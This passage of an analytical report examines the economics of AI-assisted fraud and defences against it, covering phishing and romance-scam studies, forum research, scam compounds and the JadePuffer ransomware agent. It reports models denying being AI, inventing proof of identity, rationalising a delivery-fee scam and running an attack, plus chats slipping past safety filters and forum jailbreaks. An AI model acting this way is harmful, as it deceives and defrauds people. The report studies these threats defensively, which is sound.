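Older people clicked much less often in the only trial aimed at them. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' organisations in California. Twelve people, or 11 percent, clicked a link. The emails came from templates, one of which offered a free coffee at a charity event and left a gap for the recipient's name. Eight of the 12 clicks came from the 91 emails written by Meta's model, and none came from the 73 written by DeepSeek's and OpenAI's.

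The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The trial also had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing works on some older people, but not that it works better than phishing written by people. One of the 12, a retired doctor of 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction. A count of clicks would have included him as a victim in both the trial and the real scam, even though he lost no money in the scam.

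### Writing an email now costs less than delivering it

The cost of writing phishing emails has fallen further. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) used five models to write 17,916 phishing emails based on posts from 200 public Instagram accounts. Ten to 15 posts per person gave the models enough material. The researchers put the cost at $0.002 to $0.004 per email, but their figures for the average length of GPT-4's emails and the price of OpenAI's model give about $0.012, so the range looks too low for the most expensive model. Either amount is far less than the cost of half an hour of work.

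The researchers had 70 people rate screenshots of the emails on a five-point scale of suspicion, and did not send the emails to anyone. The AI's emails scored 2.75 on average, real phishing emails 4.44, and genuine office emails 3.11 in the group that also saw the AI's, so the raters found the AI's phishing emails slightly less suspicious than genuine ones. But the raters did not know the targeted Instagram users, so they could not notice wrong details that the users themselves might.

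Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues conclude that the attacker's main problem is once again delivery. The 2024 profit estimate supports this. Spam filters start to block a web domain that sends too many emails, so an attacker has to buy a new one for about $1 after every 100 messages. That adds about a cent per email, at least twice their estimate of the cost of writing it.

### A week of chat with a person and a machine

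Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI model could build the trust that a romance scam depends on. They told participants the study was about how people form relationships online and gave each of them two chat partners on WhatsApp for seven days. One partner was a person and the other an AI agent, but participants believed both were human. Of the 32 people who started, 22 finished.

To make the agent seem human, the researchers had it split long replies into short bursts, add small typing errors, wait before answering, go offline at night and sometimes restart a conversation that had gone quiet. Both partners followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform.

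About 46 percent of participants (roughly ten people) installed the app the AI suggested, and 18 percent (roughly four) installed the one the person suggested. They also reported more trust in the AI partner and sent it 70 to 80 percent of their messages. Some briefly suspected it but accepted its excuses. One asked whether it was using AI to answer and believed its reply that it was typing between work projects.

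The gap may exaggerate what AI would add to a real scam. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, not practised scammers. They recommended a puzzle game while the AI recommended a productivity app, and some participants may have preferred the productivity app. Participants had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the study skipped the early stage when most real targets stop replying. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending money. However, the agent ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

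Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI companies' safeguards would interfere with the agent. They gave three models the agent's instructions and asked them questions such as "Are you a bot?" 300 times in total. The models denied being AI every time.

They also ran 250 invented week-long romance-scam chats through three filters that developers use to catch harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged only 2 percent of the romance chats, compared with 97.6 percent of tax scams and 75.6 percent of online shopping scams in a comparison set. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8 percent of the romance chats, all for the wrong reason, such as classing a friendly joke as harassment. The filters examined each message separately, and no single message in the trust-building stage looks harmful.

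### Ten models and a free patio set

Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, tested a shorter scam common on sites such as Facebook Marketplace. Someone offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works at the security company F-Secure, told ten current models to play the seller and get the buyer to send $70, or $35 now and $35 on delivery. The instructions discouraged pickup but never used the word "scam" or any trick to get around safety training.

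The same model also played the buyer, in four versions from credulous to guarded, with 30 conversations each. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61 percent). Running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. The table shows how each model's 120 conversations ended.

| Model playing the seller | Refused or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left or nothing settled | Buyer paid in advance | Cost per payment |
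|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 13 | 104 | 0.1¢ |
| GLM 5.3 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 102 | 0.4¢ |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 4 | 99 | 3.8¢ |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 27 | 92 | 0.3¢ |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 1 | 90 | 5.4¢ |
| Qwen 3.8 | 0 | 12 | 19 | 89 | 0.4¢ |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 1 | 78 | 2.6¢ |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 1 | 6 | 58 | 3.4¢ |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 0 | 25 | 13.3¢ |
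| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Counting only refusals would give a misleading picture of safety. Claude Opus 5.5 refused or warned the buyer in only seven conversations, but it usually turned the scam into an honest sale by letting the buyer pay on delivery. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro mostly allowed this only for the guarded buyer. Squire therefore suggests scoring models by what happens to the other person's money.

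In 472 conversations, the seller treated the exchange as a possible scam in its reasoning or messages, and the buyer still paid in 133 of them. In one case, Sonnet reasoned that the sale was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver.

A buyer's doubts helped only if they were about the seller's identity. When the seller went along with the deception, the three easier buyers paid 87 to 92 percent of the time, including one who said that paying in advance bothered them. The guarded buyer, who wanted proof that the seller was a real person who could be found again, paid 21 percent of the time. Some sellers made up that proof. Kimi gave the guarded buyer an invented phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16.

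The differences between models matter little to a criminal, who needs only one willing model. Four of the cheapest models (DeepSeek, GLM, Nemotron and Qwen) carried out the scam in 479 of 480 conversations and cost less than half a cent per payment.

The 61 percent is not a forecast for real people, because the buyers were models that were told to want the furniture and knew they were in a simulation. The same model also played both parts, so a high score may reflect a persuasive seller or a gullible buyer. The cost figures are more useful, since the price of running a model does not depend on whether the buyer is real.

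### The same scam with a paid worker and with a model

Squire's experiment leaves out three inputs to the profit formula: how many real people would pay, what the marketplace accounts cost, and how much money the fraudster loses while moving the payments. The values below are invented except where a source is named.

- One real person in 20 pays the full $70.
- Half of that goes to the people who supply payment accounts and move the money, so the net take is $35.
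- A seller account costs $85, the middle of the range that scam-compound insiders gave for the identities behind a social media profile. The site removes it after 100 conversations, which makes 85 cents per conversation.
- A worker spends 15 minutes on each conversation at the Russian wage, or $1.37. A model costs 1.5 cents, Squire's average for both sides of a conversation.

| 1,000 conversations | Paid worker | Model |
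|---|---|---|
| Victims' payments | $3,500 | $3,500 |
| Lost in moving the money | $1,750 | $1,750 |
| Seller accounts | $850 | $850 |
| Conversation | $1,368 | $15 |
| Result | loss of $468 | gain of $885 |

The model makes a money-losing scam profitable. A gang with practised workers would gain less from it. If each worker handled three chats at once, the conversations would cost $456 and the gang would earn $444 even without the model.

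Once a fraudster switches to a model, the price of conversation hardly matters, because nearly all the remaining costs come from getting seen by buyers, staying on the site and getting paid. A free model would add $15 to the profit. Accounts that lasted twice as long would add $425, and a money-moving service that took a quarter of the money instead of half would add $875. If payment apps blocked every second transfer, the gain would fall from $885 to $10.

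The comparison is closer for long romance scams. Suppose a scam needs 40 replies a day for 30 days, and the model must process about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) of instructions and chat history before each reply. At $10 per million tokens, the price Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues quote for an OpenAI model, processing that text alone would cost $36. A paid worker who needs a minute per reply would work 20 hours, which would cost $109 at the Russian wage. But a captive worker whose food, housing and guarding cost less than $1.80 per hour worked would be cheaper than the model.

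That fits what insiders told Gressel and colleagues, who held their last interviews in 2025, but it may no longer be true. Squire's conversations cost an average of roughly a quarter of a cent per message. At that rate, the same month would cost about $3, although longer chats would cost more per message because they need longer prompts.

### Whom it now pays to approach

The table applies Herley's break-even condition to Squire's scam, in which the fraudster keeps $35 from each payment.

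| | Paid worker | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Share who must pay, counting only conversation | 3.9% | 0.04% |
| Share who must pay, counting accounts too | 6.3% | 2.5% |
| Smallest net take worth pursuing if 1 in 100 pays, counting only conversation | $137 | $1.50 |
| Smallest net take worth pursuing if 1 in 100 pays, counting accounts too | $222 | $87 |

AI cuts the share of targets who have to pay before a scam breaks even to less than half its old level. If conversation were the only cost, the share would fall to a hundredth, and a model could profitably talk to almost anyone who answered. Fraudsters would no longer need an implausible story to scare off doubters, and they could pursue sums too small to pay for a worker's time. The cost of accounts removes most of that advantage.

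Scam compounds dropped targets who kept raising doubts, but a model can keep answering them for a few cents. These targets can still report the account, and if reports shorten the account's life, fraudsters have a reason to choose stories that put off suspicious people early.

The change is larger for researched emails. Herley assumed an hour of minimum-wage work per target, or $7.25. An attacker who keeps $136 from each success, the figure in the 2024 estimate, then needs about one success in 19 attempts to break even. At 1.4 cents per email, including the web domain, one success in 9,700 is enough. That makes it profitable to target many people with ordinary savings, who used to receive only mass phishing. Some kinds of fraud would still lose money if personalised, such as Storm's pharmacy emails.

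These thresholds also assume that the attacker can collect the money from every successful scam. A gang with too few money mules to do that would probably use the cheaper research to find richer victims, and leave people with small accounts alone until moving money became cheaper too.

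## What criminals had done with AI by late 2026

In theory, a cheap model can make a scam profitable that would lose money with a paid worker. Criminals who have done this have little reason to publish their results, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence. They have read underground forums, interviewed people who worked in scam compounds and examined attacks that were detected. Police and security companies have counted complaints and fake websites.

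### Little help for beginners on open forums

For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads that contained AI-related words and began between 1 November 2022 (ChatGPT came out that month) and 10 December 2025.

Software sorted the threads into 122 topics, 11 of which concerned AI. None of those 11 drew more than 100 new threads in a month. Two of the researchers then read 3,203 threads closely. They chose 600 at random, half of them spread across the topics. They used a language model to find the rest by searching for talk of "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program in ordinary words and lets AI write it. The model's picks were nearly all about coding and missed far more common uses of AI, so they would have been misleading on their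 own.

Sellers advertised "dark AI" chatbots, such as WormGPT, as having no safety rules. Hughes and colleagues saw many requests for free access but no significant evidence that beginners had learned to hack with these tools or obtained working programs from them. The apparent developers of one such chatbot wrote that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Beginners already had a better option in the ready-made scripts that circulate on the same forums. Someone who cannot program cannot tell which part of an AI-written program is broken. Experienced programmers did save time, mostly on the kind of ordinary code they also wrote in their day jobs. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw, and no market for AI services that would run a booter, manage a botnet or cash out stolen money.

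They later extended the data to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads, and read 575 from the new sample. Large numbers of forum users began using Anthropic's model Claude for coding in January 2026, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results. Others announced that they had finished an AI-assisted project and then complained that they could not make money from it, so writing the software had not been their main obstacle.

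### Bots, romance scams and shrinking returns

AI was more useful to people who already ran large numbers of fake accounts or websites, two trades that had relied on automation for years. Some forum users earned advertising money by filling websites with text and pushing them up Google's rankings, and they used models to produce more text. Others used models to make social media bots less predictable, because platforms detect automated accounts by their repetitive patterns.

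Romance scammers and people who sell faked sexual conversations used AI in three ways:

- to chat with more people at once;
- to make conversations with a few people more convincing;
- to get fake accounts past identity checks.

One forum user described answering messages with a cloned voice in real time, sending a photo with the customer's name when someone wanted proof, and, in rare cases, making a live deepfake video call. Using fake voices or video to defraud companies came up mostly in discussions of news reports. Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups commit this kind of fraud.

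Many users also reported falling income. Owners of advertising sites blamed Google's AI summaries, which answer questions without sending readers to a website, and some responded by producing even more pages. Romance scammers said that potential victims now talked to AI companions instead, or had become suspicious of anyone who sounded automated. Some moved to slower, more personal conversations at higher prices. One user guessed that if 5,000 forum members tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. Complaints from people in a crowded business are weak evidence about the total amount stolen, but they do suggest that cheap text loses value when every competitor has it.

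### Safeguards that slowed people down

Hughes and colleagues concluded, contrary to their expectations, that AI companies' safeguards made misuse harder. From late 2024, forum users found it harder to jailbreak the main chatbots (get around their safety rules). A working method usually lasted a few days or a week. Some users switched to models they could run on their own computers, which nobody else could update to block jailbreaks, but these were slower and generally worse. In 2026 the jailbreaks became more elaborate.

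This appears to conflict with the laboratory results, in which cheap models readily ran a furniture scam. The results probably differ because a request for malware is easier to recognise as harmful than a request for a friendly message. There is therefore better evidence that safeguards protect against hacking by beginners than that they protect against deception.

The researchers warn that their data come from forums that anyone can join, so they miss invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations and people who only talk in private. They argue that if AI had transformed these other groups, somebody would have started selling the methods on the open forums, as happened with earlier services. That argument has become a little weaker. In *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), Europol, the European Union's police agency, describes users leaving established forums for smaller, invitation-only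 spaces.

### Where fraudsters on Dread talked about AI

In a second forum study, *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a discussion forum on the anonymous Tor network, dating from February 2018 to January 2026. They assigned each community to one of six stages of fraud and searched for 32 AI-related expressions, including product names and words such as "deepfake".

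| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen payment cards | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks and their security | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

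The hacking community accounted for 62 percent of all AI mentions. AI came up about 1.4 times a month before ChatGPT's release and 29 times a month afterwards. The first mention in the execution stage came 18 months after the release, and the first in the extraction stage after 27 months.

The small size of the last two stages only partly explains their low count. If their members had mentioned AI as often as the average Dread user, there would have been about 52 mentions instead of eight. Mentions are an imperfect measure of use, though, because someone can post a news story about deepfakes without ever making one, and a launderer can use ChatGPT to write a letter to a bank without telling anyone.

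Despite its name, the "execution" community discusses banks' security and fraud alerts, so its lack of AI talk is not evidence about how scammers talk to victims. The shortage of AI talk among launderers is more informative, because the cost of moving the money limited mass phishing long before AI, and there is no sign in these discussions that AI has made it cheaper. Sundriyal and colleagues could not tell whether AI had reached its limit in the later stages, had not yet been adopted there, or was something forum members preferred not to discuss semi-publicly.

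### Daily use inside scam compounds

People from the scam compounds of Southeast Asia gave a very different account. Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews from late 2024 into 2025, and all 34 insiders they asked said staff used ChatGPT every day. Thirty mentioned using a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, to reach it. Managers had told staff to avoid Chinese models for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government.

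Workers copied text into ChatGPT and pasted the answer into the chat with the victim. They mainly used it to rewrite rough drafts in a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional, to translate messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Italian, and to draft replies based on the victim's earlier messages. They used face-swapping software to hold brief video calls with victims who wanted proof that the person in the photos was real.

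Fewer than 35 percent of these insiders described attempts at fuller automation. Some compounds had models write varied opening messages, saved instructions that had worked well, or tested having one worker run several AI-assisted conversations at once. Nobody described a model running the whole trust-building stage alone, and senior staff still handled the final stage. The syndicates' own software teams included AI specialists.

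The researchers reached insiders through charities and personal contacts, so the 34 do not represent a random sample of compounds. But the insiders would have had little reason to make up the use of a translation tool, and their agreement makes it likely that AI was routine in at least the larger operations. Model prices have fallen since the interviews ended in 2025, so the compounds may automate more now than the insiders described.

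With ChatGPT, a worker no longer needed to write fluent Italian to deceive an Italian, which widened the pool of both workers and victims. ChatGPT also made each hour workers spent in conversation more productive, and those hours were the main limit on this kind of scam.

### What ransomware gangs do with AI

In a RUSI commentary, Lyne and MacColl doubt that AI has eased the main constraint on ransomware. They discount the fear that models good at finding software flaws will give criminals a flood of new victims, because they think access to victims was never scarce. Leaked chats from the Black Basta gang show members discussing ChatGPT for routine tasks such as writing phishing emails, fixing faulty code and checking stolen email addresses.

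They expect AI to matter more after the break-in. Gangs copy whole databases and often lack the time, knowledge or English to find the valuable parts. One group, FulcrumSec, used a language model to search stolen data for material it could use against the victim in negotiations. This may make victims more likely to pay, which cheaper access to their systems does not.

Lyne and MacColl expect gangs to change slowly as long as the old methods make money. Ransom payments are falling, so by that reasoning gangs have a growing incentive to experiment.

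### JadePuffer and AI-written attack code

In late June 2026, an attacker used an AI agent, a model that can run commands and act on the results, for most of a ransomware attack. The security company Sysdig disclosed the attack on 1 July and named the attacker JadePuffer. According to the news site CyberScoop, the agent scouted the network, stole login details, moved into connected systems, encrypted and destroyed data, and delivered the ransom note. It retried steps that failed, and Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* reports that it once rewrote its exploit code in 31 seconds.

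A Sysdig researcher told Axios that someone with no ransomware skills could potentially do the same. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), a blog post by another security company, is more sceptical. A person, apparently unskilled, still directed the model. The attacker kept no decryption keys, so the victim could not have recovered the files even by paying. There was also no usable bitcoin address, and an Expel analyst suggested to Axios that the model might have made one up.

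JadePuffer's agent did the technical work that used to keep beginners out, but failed at the part that brings in money. If victims have no way to pay, a ransomware attack has a conversion rate of zero, although they still lose their data.

Axios describes two other cases from the same weeks. The security company Sygnia says a lone hacker used AI to finish a cloud attack in 72 hours that would normally have taken weeks. Researchers at Elastic found AI-generated malware in a fraud against financial organisations in Mexico. The lone hacker relied on well-known tactics, and JadePuffer's agent used a flaw already listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so neither case contradicts the forum finding that nobody credibly reported discovering new flaws with AI. AI made the attacks faster, which leaves defenders less time to install a fix.

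Investigators often identify AI-assisted attacks through the attackers' mistakes, such as leaving instructions to the model inside the malware or leaving a server open to anyone. Careful attackers leave fewer such clues, so the known cases probably make criminals who use AI look clumsier than they are. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publicise the most dramatic cases.

### Complaints, losses and scam websites

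The FBI began counting complaints that referred to AI separately in its report on 2025. There were 22,364, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. The table compares the losses from those complaints with the wider totals. Its complaint counts come from HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*, its cryptocurrency losses from CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026), and its 2024 total from an FBI figure that Sundriyal and colleagues cite.

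| Reported to the FBI | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 859,532 | 1,008,597 | +17% |
| Total losses | $16.6 billion | $20.9 billion | +26% |
| Losses involving cryptocurrency | $9.2 billion | $11.3 billion | +23% |
| Losses in complaints that mention AI | not counted | $0.9 billion | – |

About 2 percent of complaints to the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, mentioned AI, and they accounted for about 4 percent of the losses. The largest losses came from old types of crime: investment fraud ($8.6 billion), business email compromise, which is fraud through fake or hijacked company email ($3 billion), and fake technical support ($2.1 billion). These three made up about two thirds of all losses.

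Europol's assessment mainly covers developments in 2025, though Riehle (2026), in *IOCTA 2026*, dates it to 28 April 2026. Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime and says AI lowers the barrier to entry and helps fraudsters tailor their approach to each victim. The claim about tailoring fits the evidence from the compounds. The claim about the barrier to entry conflicts with what Hughes and colleagues found on the forums, at least for hacking.

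Detections of scam websites have risen faster than complaints. *Online Scam Volumes Double to Overtake Phishing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports figures from the security company Akamai and its partner Bolster AI. They detected about 3.2 million scams, such as fake shops and investment sites, between July and September 2025, and 6.4 million between April and June 2026. Phishing detections rose by 61 percent over the year.

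Akamai credits AI with part of this growth, but also reports that the average phishing attack lasted 48 days at the end of 2025 and only 22 days by the second quarter of 2026. If detections rose by 61 percent while the average attack lasted less than half as long, the number online at any moment would have fallen by about a quarter. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different periods, but it shows how the count of new attacks can rise while people's exposure to them stays level or drops. Better detection software would also raise the count.

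### Why rising losses do not show that AI caused them

Reported losses in the United States rose by $4.3 billion in 2025. For AI to account for the whole increase, it would have had to cause nearly five times the losses in the complaints that mention it. That is possible, because victims usually cannot tell whether a model wrote a message. But a complaint can also mention AI for reasons unrelated to how the fraud worked, such as when the fraudster advertised a trading program that supposedly used AI.

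Much of the increase in losses came from a rise in the number of complaints. The average loss per complaint rose by only about 7 percent, from roughly $19,300 to $20,700. More complaints could mean more fraud, more people willing to report it, or both.

A shift to cryptocurrency, which makes stolen money easier to move, does not explain the growth in losses either. Cryptocurrency accounted for about half of the rise, but it had also accounted for just over half of the losses in 2024, and losses grew at a similar rate with and without it. AI could explain such broad growth, but so could better-organised gangs or greater public awareness of where to complain.

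Even if we knew exactly which scams used AI, we would not know how many losses it caused. Suppose a scam compound takes money from 100 people a month, and every worker uses ChatGPT. All 100 losses are linked to AI, but if the same workers would have deceived 90 people with a phrasebook and a translation website, AI caused only ten of the losses. Nobody has measured how many people a compound would deceive without AI, because that requires a comparable compound that doesn't use it. Losses could also stay flat while AI did real damage, if banks were stopping more payments at the same time.

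### How both pictures can be true

The forum studies mostly cover beginners and small operators, and the compound interviews cover large employers. AI may have automated the gangs' work without making it easy for others to do. If 100 gangs each deceive 50 people a month, and AI lets each handle a fifth more conversations with the same success rate, the number of victims rises from 5,000 to 6,000 without any new criminals or forum posts. A gang that finds a better method also has no reason to share it with competitors.

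Beginners on forums also wanted help with code, where ready-made scripts were already cheap, while the compounds wanted help with conversation, which forced labourers had been doing. A tool that writes fluent messages is much more useful to the compounds.

Forum discussions of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined steadily. Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods had started to work and people no longer needed advice. People could also have stopped posting because the methods failed, so we can't tell which happened from the number of threads.

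A packaged service that finds victims, talks to them and collects the money for inexperienced customers would be a clear sign that AI was bringing newcomers into crime. Hughes and colleagues had found no such service by July 2026. After the JadePuffer attack, the security company ZeroFox reported a surge in criminal chatbots and stolen AI accounts, but had seen no ready-made kits for attacks by AI agents.

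But sellers could hide such a service in private groups, so the payments are a better place to look. If AI mainly helps established gangs, traced scam money should keep flowing to roughly the same organisations in larger amounts. If it turns beginners into scammers, investigators should find many more separate recipients with no criminal history, most of them earning little. To tell these apart, investigators would have to group the bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets used by each gang, which may number in the thousands, as Chainalysis does for ransomware. The FBI's annual totals don't show this because they cover victims and losses, not recipients.

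## Defences against deception: filters, logins, payments and liability

Software updates can't fix human judgement, but scammers still depend on systems that companies control. They need a service to deliver the message, often a login page to copy, and a bank or payment app to move the money. A defence at one of these points can work even when the victim fully believes the scam.

### What email filters can still see

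The simplest filters compare each new email with ones they have already caught. This works well when a million people receive the same text. Spammers varied their wording with templates long before AI, but those variants still shared most of their text. A language model can write each email from scratch, so two emails from the same campaign may have no sentences in common.

Other detectors look for signs of phishing in the text, such as deadlines, threats and requests for a password. Chen, Wu and colleagues tested ten detectors for *SoK* (2026), a review of AI-written phishing that is separate from the 2019 review with the same short title. They scored each detector on a scale where 1 means it sorted phishing from genuine messages perfectly and 0 means it did no better than guessing. Nine of the ten scored lower on AI-written messages than on human-written ones. SecureNet, the best on human-written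 messages, dropped from 0.78 to 0.53. The two sets of messages came from different collections, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

Two of their other tests are cleaner. In one, they rewrote the same 1,600 phishing messages in different ways. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mostly swapped in synonyms, but only 0.46 when a model could rephrase freely. In the other, they kept the prompts the same and changed the model that wrote the emails. SecureNet caught only 7.4 percent of the emails written by DeepSeek's model, while an older type of classifier caught 87.8 percent. Both had an overall score of only 0.20, which suggests that the older classifier also flagged a lot of genuine email.

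Email providers can't simply make their filters stricter, because stricter filters also flag more genuine email. Suppose one email in 1,000 is phishing, and a filter catches 90 percent of phishing emails but wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 emails, it would catch 90 phishing emails and hide 999 genuine ones, which few users would accept.

*SoK* also found that the emails one leading detector missed had much less urgent wording and fewer requests for login details than the emails it caught. Language models can easily leave out both. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) found that rewording phishing emails with a language model made every detector it tested less accurate, although detectors that were themselves language models held up better than traditional ones.

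These experiments tested only the text. An email provider can also see how old the sender's domain is, whether the message passed authentication, where its links lead and whether the recipient has ever written to that address. Better writing changes none of this, and phishers still have to keep buying new domains. The benchmark shows that text has become a weaker signal, but it doesn't measure how many AI-written emails reach inboxes.

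Reports from users help too, because one report can lead a security team to delete the same email from everyone else's inbox. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) found that, in simulated attacks on a financial technology company, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked in 36 to 55 percent of cases. Reporting protects less when each employee receives a different email, unless the emails share a sender or link.

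### Logins that check the website for the user

A passkey replaces the password with a pair of cryptographic keys. It works like this:

1. When someone creates a passkey for a bank's website, their phone or computer generates two matching keys. It sends the public key to the bank and keeps the private key.
2. At each login, the bank's site sends a random number, called a challenge. The browser passes it to the device together with the address of the page that is asking.
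3. The device looks for a private key that belongs to that address. If it finds one, and the user unlocks it with a fingerprint, face or PIN, it signs the challenge.
4. The bank checks the signature with the public key.

A perfect copy of a bank's login page at a different address cannot collect a usable login, because the user's device has no key for that address. Relaying the real site's login challenge through the fake page, the method the phishing service Tycoon 2FA used against one-time codes, fails for the same reason. Even a user who is completely fooled has no password or code to give away.

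Passkeys are the closest equivalent to the browser updates that ended most exploit kits, because a few companies, mainly Apple, Google and Microsoft, build them into the devices and browsers that most people use. Adoption is large but incomplete. Google said in late 2024 that people had used passkeys on more than 800 million of its accounts, but that figure doesn't show how many of those accounts have stopped accepting passwords. If a login page offers "try another way", a phisher can use that option too, so sites get the full benefit only when they remove the weaker methods.

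Passkeys leave other routes open to attackers. Malware on the victim's computer can steal a logged-in session. A caller posing as an employee can persuade a company's help desk to reset an account. Most importantly, passkeys don't stop a victim from logging in to the real bank and choosing to send the money. Fake investments, romance scams and the free patio set offer all work that way.

### Staff training and click rates

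Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. The best trial of this method, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025), followed more than 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, through ten fake phishing emails over eight months. The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking.

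Trained employees clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more. In the control group, a message about an Outlook password fooled under 2 percent, while one about a change to the holiday policy fooled 31 percent. By the eighth month, 56 percent of all employees had clicked at least once. Employees closed over half of the lessons in less than ten seconds. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19 percent less likely to click later, but people who finish a lesson may already be more careful. How recently someone had taken the compulsory annual course made no difference.

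Rozema and Davis found no significant effect from training in their trial of 12,511 employees, but only 462 of them were in the untrained group. With a click rate of around 10 percent, a group of that size gives the true rate only to within about 3 points either way. The trial could easily have missed an improvement as small as the hospital's, so the two results are compatible. Here too, harder emails roughly doubled the click rate, from 7 to 15 percent.

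A much more encouraging study, *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), reports that frequent simulations with immediate feedback cut employees' susceptibility by 52 percent within six to eight months. By the paper's own account, the design did not fully rule out other explanations, and one dip in susceptibility came when about a quarter of the staff were on leave in any given week. New employees made up less than 10 percent of the workforce but accounted for about 25 percent of the successful attacks, so training may help most in someone's first months.

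People also differ in ways that a short lesson doesn't change. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 campaigns of fake emails sent to 19,341 university employees from 2016 to 2020. Employees who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for everyone else. The researchers attribute most of that gap to lasting differences between people. But clicking and then seeing the lesson also seemed to raise the chance of clicking next time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The researchers suggest that a mistake without consequences can make people bolder. Lessons that used emotion or rules of thumb, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the effect.

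Clicks exaggerate the danger somewhat, because only about 3 percent of recipients in the same data entered their login details on the fake page. Even so, training compares unfavourably with AI. Training at the hospital reduced the chance of clicking by about a tenth, while personalised emails in the German university trial got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. If 10 percent of untrained staff click on a generic email, about 9 percent of trained staff would click on it, but about 27 percent of trained staff would click on a personalised one.

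### Making banks pay for scams

When a customer is deceived into making a payment, British banks call it an authorised push payment (APP) because the customer approved it. For years the victim usually bore the loss unless the bank had joined a voluntary refund scheme. In 2023, banks in the scheme refunded 68 percent of the money their customers lost, and firms outside it refunded 17 percent.

Since October 2024, Britain's Payment Systems Regulator has required banks to refund deceived customers within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. A bank may deduct up to £100, and can refuse if the customer was too careless, unless the customer was vulnerable. The rule excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and transfers between a person's own accounts.

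The most important change was that the bank receiving the money now pays half of each refund. That bank holds the money mule's account, and before the rule it generally paid nothing. Suppose that better checks on new accounts would cost a bank £1 million a year and stop £3 million of scam payments into them. Before the rule, the bank would have spent its own money to protect other banks' customers. Now it would save £1.5 million on refunds if all those payments were eligible, which is more than the checks cost.

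Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned, found that firms responded to this incentive. One firm that had not been in the voluntary scheme said the rule led its chief executive to order a review. It then added new detection software, held back risky payments and monitored incoming money more closely. Its losses were about 50 percent below its forecast. Banks also phoned customers during scams to "break the spell".

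| Measure | Before the rule | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month within Britain | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Scam losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Share of scam losses that banks refunded | 54% | 65% |
| Scam payments abroad, per year | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |
| Scam payments to crypto exchanges, per year | £59 million (2023) | £153 million (2025) |

Payment Systems Regulator (2026) data show that banks had refunded 88 percent of eligible losses, or £316 million, by March 2026. The 65 percent in the table is lower because it includes losses that the rule does not cover.

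There is little sign that guaranteed refunds have made customers careless, as critics had feared, perhaps because only 24 percent of people in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule. Banks rejected about 3 percent of claims because the customer had not taken enough care. A few firms suspect that more customers are inventing scams to claim refunds, but they can rarely prove it.

Banks recovered from criminals only 16 percent of the value of eligible claims, so refunds moved the rest of the loss from victims to banks. Refunds reduce harm only to the extent that bearing these losses leads banks to stop more fraudulent payments.

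### Did scam losses fall?

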